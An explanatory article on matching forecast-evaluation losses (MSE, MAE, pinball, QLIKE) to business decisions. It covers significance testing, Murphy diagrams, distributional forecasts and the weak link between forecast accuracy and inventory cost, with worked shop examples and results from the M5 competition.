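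A finance department that adds up forecasts for 500 products to set a purchasing budget should use squared error, because it needs forecasts of the mean, and means add up. It should also score the total. Suppose all 500 products have the shop's demand, independently of one another, and every forecast is 0.1 units below the mean. The MSE for each product rises by only 0.01, or 0.3 per cent, so the bias would be hard to notice product by product. But the forecast total is 50 units too low each day, and its MSE is 2.7 times what it would be without the bias.

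To decide how much to stock, the shop needs a quantile of demand over the period the stock has to cover, at the level given by the newsvendor formula. If it gets a delivery every three days, it needs the 75 per cent quantile of three-day demand. That quantile is 13 when demand is independent from day to day, whereas the three daily quantiles add up to 15. The evaluation should therefore apply the pinball loss to three-day totals.

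A clinic that tells patients how long they will typically wait needs the median, which is the target of absolute error. If five patients waited 5, 10, 10, 15 and 110 minutes, the median is 10 minutes, while the mean is 30, which is far from what any of them experienced. A patient with a train to catch would rather know the 90 per cent quantile, and a manager who wants to know patients' total waiting time needs the mean.

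Choosing MAE out of habit does most harm when forecasting intermittent demand for spare parts. Suppose a workshop uses a part at random, 0.4 times a week on average, and a replacement takes four weeks to arrive. The median for any single week is 0. Demand over the four weeks is Poisson with mean 1.6, and the workshop needs 4 parts on the shelf to have at least a 95 per cent chance of not running out. The purchasing budget needs the mean, 1.6 parts every four weeks. Neither 4 nor 1.6 is a median, so a low MAE on weekly forecasts is no evidence that a method is good for either purpose.

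The table lists the forecast that minimizes each of the five losses for the shop, where demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6 units. The last column is the expected daily cost of stocking that number if each lost sale costs 3 and each leftover unit costs 1.

| Loss | What it estimates | Shop's best forecast | Expected cost if stocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | mean | 3.5 | 3.00 |
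| MAE | median | 3 to 4 | 3.50 to 2.50 |
| MAPE | median weighted towards small outcomes | 2 | 5.17 |
| SMAPE | no simple description | 4 | 2.50 |
| Pinball loss, τ = 0.75 | 75 per cent quantile | 5 | 2.17 |

SMAPE ranks second on cost only by coincidence. Its target does not depend on the cost of a lost sale, and if leftovers cost more than lost sales, a forecast of 4 would be too high.

### Testing a difference in average loss

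The standard test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate is the one that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. The analyst computes the difference in loss for each period,

dₜ = L(x₁ₜ, yₜ) − L(x₂ₜ, yₜ),

and divides the average difference by its standard error. If the two forecasts have equal expected loss, the result behaves roughly like a standard normal variable, so values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be chance. When forecasts look several periods ahead, neighbouring errors share the same surprises, and the standard error has to allow for the correlation between them.

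Suppose one forecaster always gives the shop 3.5 and another always gives 4. On a day with demand y, their squared errors differ by (4 − y)² − (3.5 − y)² = 3.75 − y. This difference averages 0.25 in favour of 3.5, but its standard deviation is 1.71, the same as that of demand, so it takes about 187 days of data for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. Under absolute error, 3.5 and 4 have the same expected loss because both are medians, so no amount of data would show that either is better.

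The test works for any loss whose differences have a finite variance and are reasonably stable over time. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, recommends MASE because it has the properties the test needs, which various other criteria lack. The percentage errors in Gneiting's simulation are an extreme example, as they have no finite average.

Pooling thousands of series creates the opposite problem, because almost any difference becomes significant. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, reports that the winning M5 entry had a lower MSE than a simple exponential smoothing benchmark on only 58.5 per cent of series. With 30,000 independent series, that share would be about 30 standard errors from an even split, but the real evidence is weaker because sales of products in the same store rise and fall together. Kolassa calls the advantage "certainly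 statistically significant, but not overwhelming". Only 7.5 per cent of teams beat the benchmark on the official measure. A retailer can't use a significance test to judge whether the gain justifies the cost of a more complicated system.

### How much a mismatch costs

Several large comparisons have found that training on one loss and evaluating by another makes little difference, although theory suggests it could make forecasts much worse. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (Koutsandreas et al., 2021) compared the average ranks of forecasting methods in a large empirical study. The ranks differed only slightly between measures, especially within a category such as percentage or scaled errors, and the mismatch between training and evaluation had little effect on final accuracy. Cerqueira (2025) writes in *ModelRadar* that most measures agree on the best model when the sample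 is large enough.

Makridakis (1991), in *Exponential smoothing*, fitted three smoothing methods to the 1,001 series of the first M-competition using both symmetric and asymmetric losses. In the great majority of cases, the choice of loss did not affect accuracy on later data. Bermúdez and colleagues (2006) reported that a smoothing method fitted to a mixture of MAPE, RMSE and MAE gave better forecasts than one fitted to a single measure, even when they evaluated the forecasts by that measure.

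One reason is that the choice of loss can change a smoothing method only slightly. In the simplest form, the forecast is a weighted average of past values, and the loss only affects how quickly the weights shrink for older values. Fitting it by MAE doesn't turn the average into a median. A neural network or a set of decision trees can learn whichever statistic minimizes the expected loss, so the 1991 result is weak evidence about these models.

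The other reason is that the mean and the median are close for many series. The next table gives the loss a perfectly informed forecaster would incur by reporting the wrong one.

| Demand | Median | Mean | Extra MSE from reporting the median | Extra MAE from reporting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 0.1 | 100 | 100.5 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.3 | 100 | 104.6 | 2.1% | 1.1% |
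| Lognormal, σ = 0.8 | 100 | 137.7 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Poisson, mean 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 40% | 34% |

For a series such as a country's electricity consumption, any real difference in skill between two methods will outweigh the effect of scoring mean forecasts with MAE. For a slow-selling product, a method could be much better at forecasting the mean and still have the higher MAE. Studies that mostly use monthly or quarterly business series will therefore find agreement that doesn't carry over to daily sales in a single shop. Average ranks can also hide a systematic bias. If every method in a study forecasts the mean, MAE may rank them sensibly even though a forecast of zero would have a lower MAE than any of them.

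Hewamalage and colleagues ranked the 50 best entries in the M5 retail sales forecasting competition by several measures and correlated the rankings. MASE and RMSSE, which differ mainly in whether they use absolute or squared errors, had a correlation of 0.94. The official measure, RMSSE weighted by dollar sales, had a correlation of only 0.73 with unweighted RMSSE and 0.49 with SMAPE. MAE weighted by dollar sales had a correlation of 0.01 with SMAPE.

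In this competition, the weight that each series received changed the ranking more than the choice between squared and absolute errors did, which is a good reason to take the fourth step in the list above seriously. But the comparison probably understates the importance of the target for shop-level forecasts. Eleven of the competition's 12 levels consist of aggregate series, such as total sales in a store, and the mean and the median are close for series that sell in large volumes. They are not close at the lowest level, where a multiplier of zero minimised SMAPE. Hewamalage and colleagues also warn that correlations between unstable measures are unreliable.

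### When two consistent losses disagree

Choosing which statistic to forecast doesn't fully determine how forecasts rank, because many losses target the same statistic. The true mean has the lowest expected loss under every loss that targets the mean, including squared error and QLIKE, but forecasters rarely know it, and these losses can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose one forecaster always predicts 3 for the shop and another always predicts 4.1. The forecast of 3 has the lower expected squared error (3.17 against 3.28), but the forecast of 4.1 has the lower expected QLIKE (0.168 against 0.169).

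Disagreement is also possible when neither forecaster makes a mistake. Suppose a café's demand is 1, 3, 10 or 20 units, each equally often. Forecaster A always knows when demand will be 1 and when it will be 3 but can't tell 10 from 20, so A forecasts 15 on busy days. Forecaster B always knows when demand will be 10 and when it will be 20 but can't tell 1 from 3, so B forecasts 2 on quiet days. Each reports the correct mean given what they know.

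| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean QLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5 | 0.029 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.072 |

Patton (2020) showed that all consistent losses rank two forecasts the same way if both are correct given the information they use and one forecaster knows everything the other knows. If the models are wrong, if their parameters contain estimation error, or if each forecaster knows something the other doesn't, the ranking can depend on which consistent loss the analyst picks.

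Ehm and colleagues devised a way to check whether the ranking of forecasters depends on which loss consistent for the mean is used. Every such loss is a weighted combination of threshold costs, like that of the shop's delivery van. A user with threshold θ acts when the forecast is above θ, and loses |y − θ| if the outcome y falls on the other side of θ from the forecast, and nothing otherwise. A Murphy diagram, named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, plots the average of this cost against θ for each forecaster. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster is at least as good under every loss consistent for the mean. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much weight each threshold gets.

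In the café, A's curve is above zero only for thresholds between 10 and 20, and B's only for thresholds between 1 and 3. A is therefore the better forecast for a user deciding whether demand will cover a fixed cost of 2 units, and B is better if the fixed cost is 15 units. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, so A's errors on the busy days dominate the score. QLIKE weights a threshold θ by 1/θ², which gives the quiet days more weight.

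The same weights explain the result for the shop. Forecasts of 3 and 4.1 lead to different actions only at thresholds between them, where acting costs θ − 3.5 more on average than not acting. The forecast of 4.1 is therefore better at thresholds from 3 to 3.5, and the forecast of 3 is better from 3.5 to 4.1. Equal weights favour 3 because the second range is longer, but QLIKE narrowly favours 4.1 because it gives more weight to low thresholds.

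If the curves cross, an analyst can choose the weights by asking which thresholds users face. With few outcomes, though, the curves are noisy, and a small crossing may be due to chance. Quantile forecasts have a similar diagram.

### Forecasting the distribution first

A company that needs a mean for its budget, a quantile for its stock and a median for its customers could train three models, or it could forecast the whole distribution once and read off each number. If a lost sale becomes more expensive and the shop's τ rises from 0.75 to 0.9 as a result, the stock figure changes from 5 to 6 without retraining.

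Totals are harder, because the distribution for each day doesn't show whether busy days cluster. Forecasters usually simulate, say, a thousand possible versions of the next three days, add up each one and take the 75 per cent quantile of the totals. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* recommends forecasting the joint distribution but warns that methods for evaluating such forecasts are still at an early stage. The logarithmic score, a common choice, can give a better score to a distribution whose parts don't add up to the total than to the correct one.

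Evaluation is easier for a single series. The CRPS scores the whole distribution, and Gneiting shows that any consistent loss can be used to score it too. The evaluator computes the target statistic from the distribution and applies the loss to that number. This gives a proper scoring rule, so forecasters can't expect to improve their score by reporting a distribution they don't believe. The company can therefore rank distributions by their usefulness for stock and separately for budgets, and can choose a different model for each.

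Forecasting a distribution can be simple. Kolassa compared several simple methods on the M5 competition's quantile task, scoring them by a weighted and scaled pinball loss. One method used the quantiles of each series' past sales on the same weekday. Its average loss over the 12 aggregation levels was 0.428, against 0.813 for a Poisson distribution fitted to each series and 1.872 for a more flexible pair of count distributions. The gap was much smaller for single products in single stores, where the losses were 0.310, 0.360 and 0.349 respectively. The flexible distributions may have had numerical problems at higher levels, but Kolassa did not investigate this.

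A forecast distribution has to be accurate in the part that the decision uses. A model may forecast the mean well and still be wrong about the 5 per cent of days with the highest demand, and a stock decision at τ = 0.95 depends on those days.

### When better forecasts don't improve decisions

The forecast that scores best under a sensible loss may not save money. Van der Haar, Sagaert and Boute studied stock ordering at three large Belgian food companies. According to the summary in the journal Foresight, which published the study in 2025, one result was that better forecasts do not necessarily lead to better inventory decisions.

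*Integrating Forecasting and Inventory Decisions Using Machine Learning* compares two ways of using the same kind of data. A company can forecast demand and then calculate the best order from the forecast, or it can train a model to predict the best order directly. Direct prediction led to substantial savings for products with smooth demand. The two-step approach was better for erratic and lumpy products, where sales vary widely in size and often drop to zero. One possible reason is that sparse sales give a model that learns orders directly few informative days to learn from. But the study covers three companies in one industry, so the types of products that suit each approach could differ at other companies.

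Direct prediction matches the training loss to the purpose as closely as possible by using the cost itself as the loss. For a single day with proportional costs, this is the pinball loss. The problem is more complicated when leftovers carry over, because today's order affects tomorrow's. In *Supervised learning for integrated forecasting and inventory control*, van der Haar, Wellens and colleagues train models on custom losses for orders over several periods, using information such as promotions and without assuming a distribution for demand. This approach is less flexible, because a model trained on one set of costs doesn't produce a forecast that the finance department can use, and it usually needs retraining when the costs change.

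Part of the gap between accuracy and cost comes from scoring with the wrong loss, for example when the shop stocks the mean instead of the 75 per cent quantile. Other causes, such as pack sizes, remain even with the right loss.

Kolassa gives the example of a product that sells 3 units in a week. A forecast of 4 is better than a forecast of 6, but if the store has none left and can only order packs of 8, it orders one pack either way. If it already has 6 units, it orders nothing under either forecast. Of 929 products at a European retailer, only 18 per cent came in packs of one, and the most common pack held 12. Kolassa also computed 97.5 per cent quantiles for the M5 products, a level that a cautious store might stock to. Between 73 and 90 per cent of these quantiles, depending on the method, were no higher than 6 units. In the running example, a shop that could buy only packs of six would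 order one pack under all five forecasts in the table above, at an expected cost of 2.50 a day.

Kolassa concludes that gains in retail forecast accuracy usually have a surprisingly small effect on stock. He argues that the studies cited as evidence of large savings don't apply to supermarkets, because they concern a pharmaceutical company's monthly sales, aircraft spare parts, or model settings that are unrealistic for retail. His evidence is indirect, since he compares forecasts with pack sizes and doesn't simulate ordering. He notes that promotions are an exception. A promotion can sell far more than one pack, so an error in forecasting it does change the order.

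Companies can measure the effect themselves by replaying past months. They apply the ordering rule to each set of forecasts, using the real pack sizes, delivery days and prices, and add up the cost of lost sales and leftovers. Kolassa calls for published studies of this kind, because most existing studies make ad hoc assumptions about how stores are supplied. A fair replay also needs an estimate of demand on days when the shop sold out.
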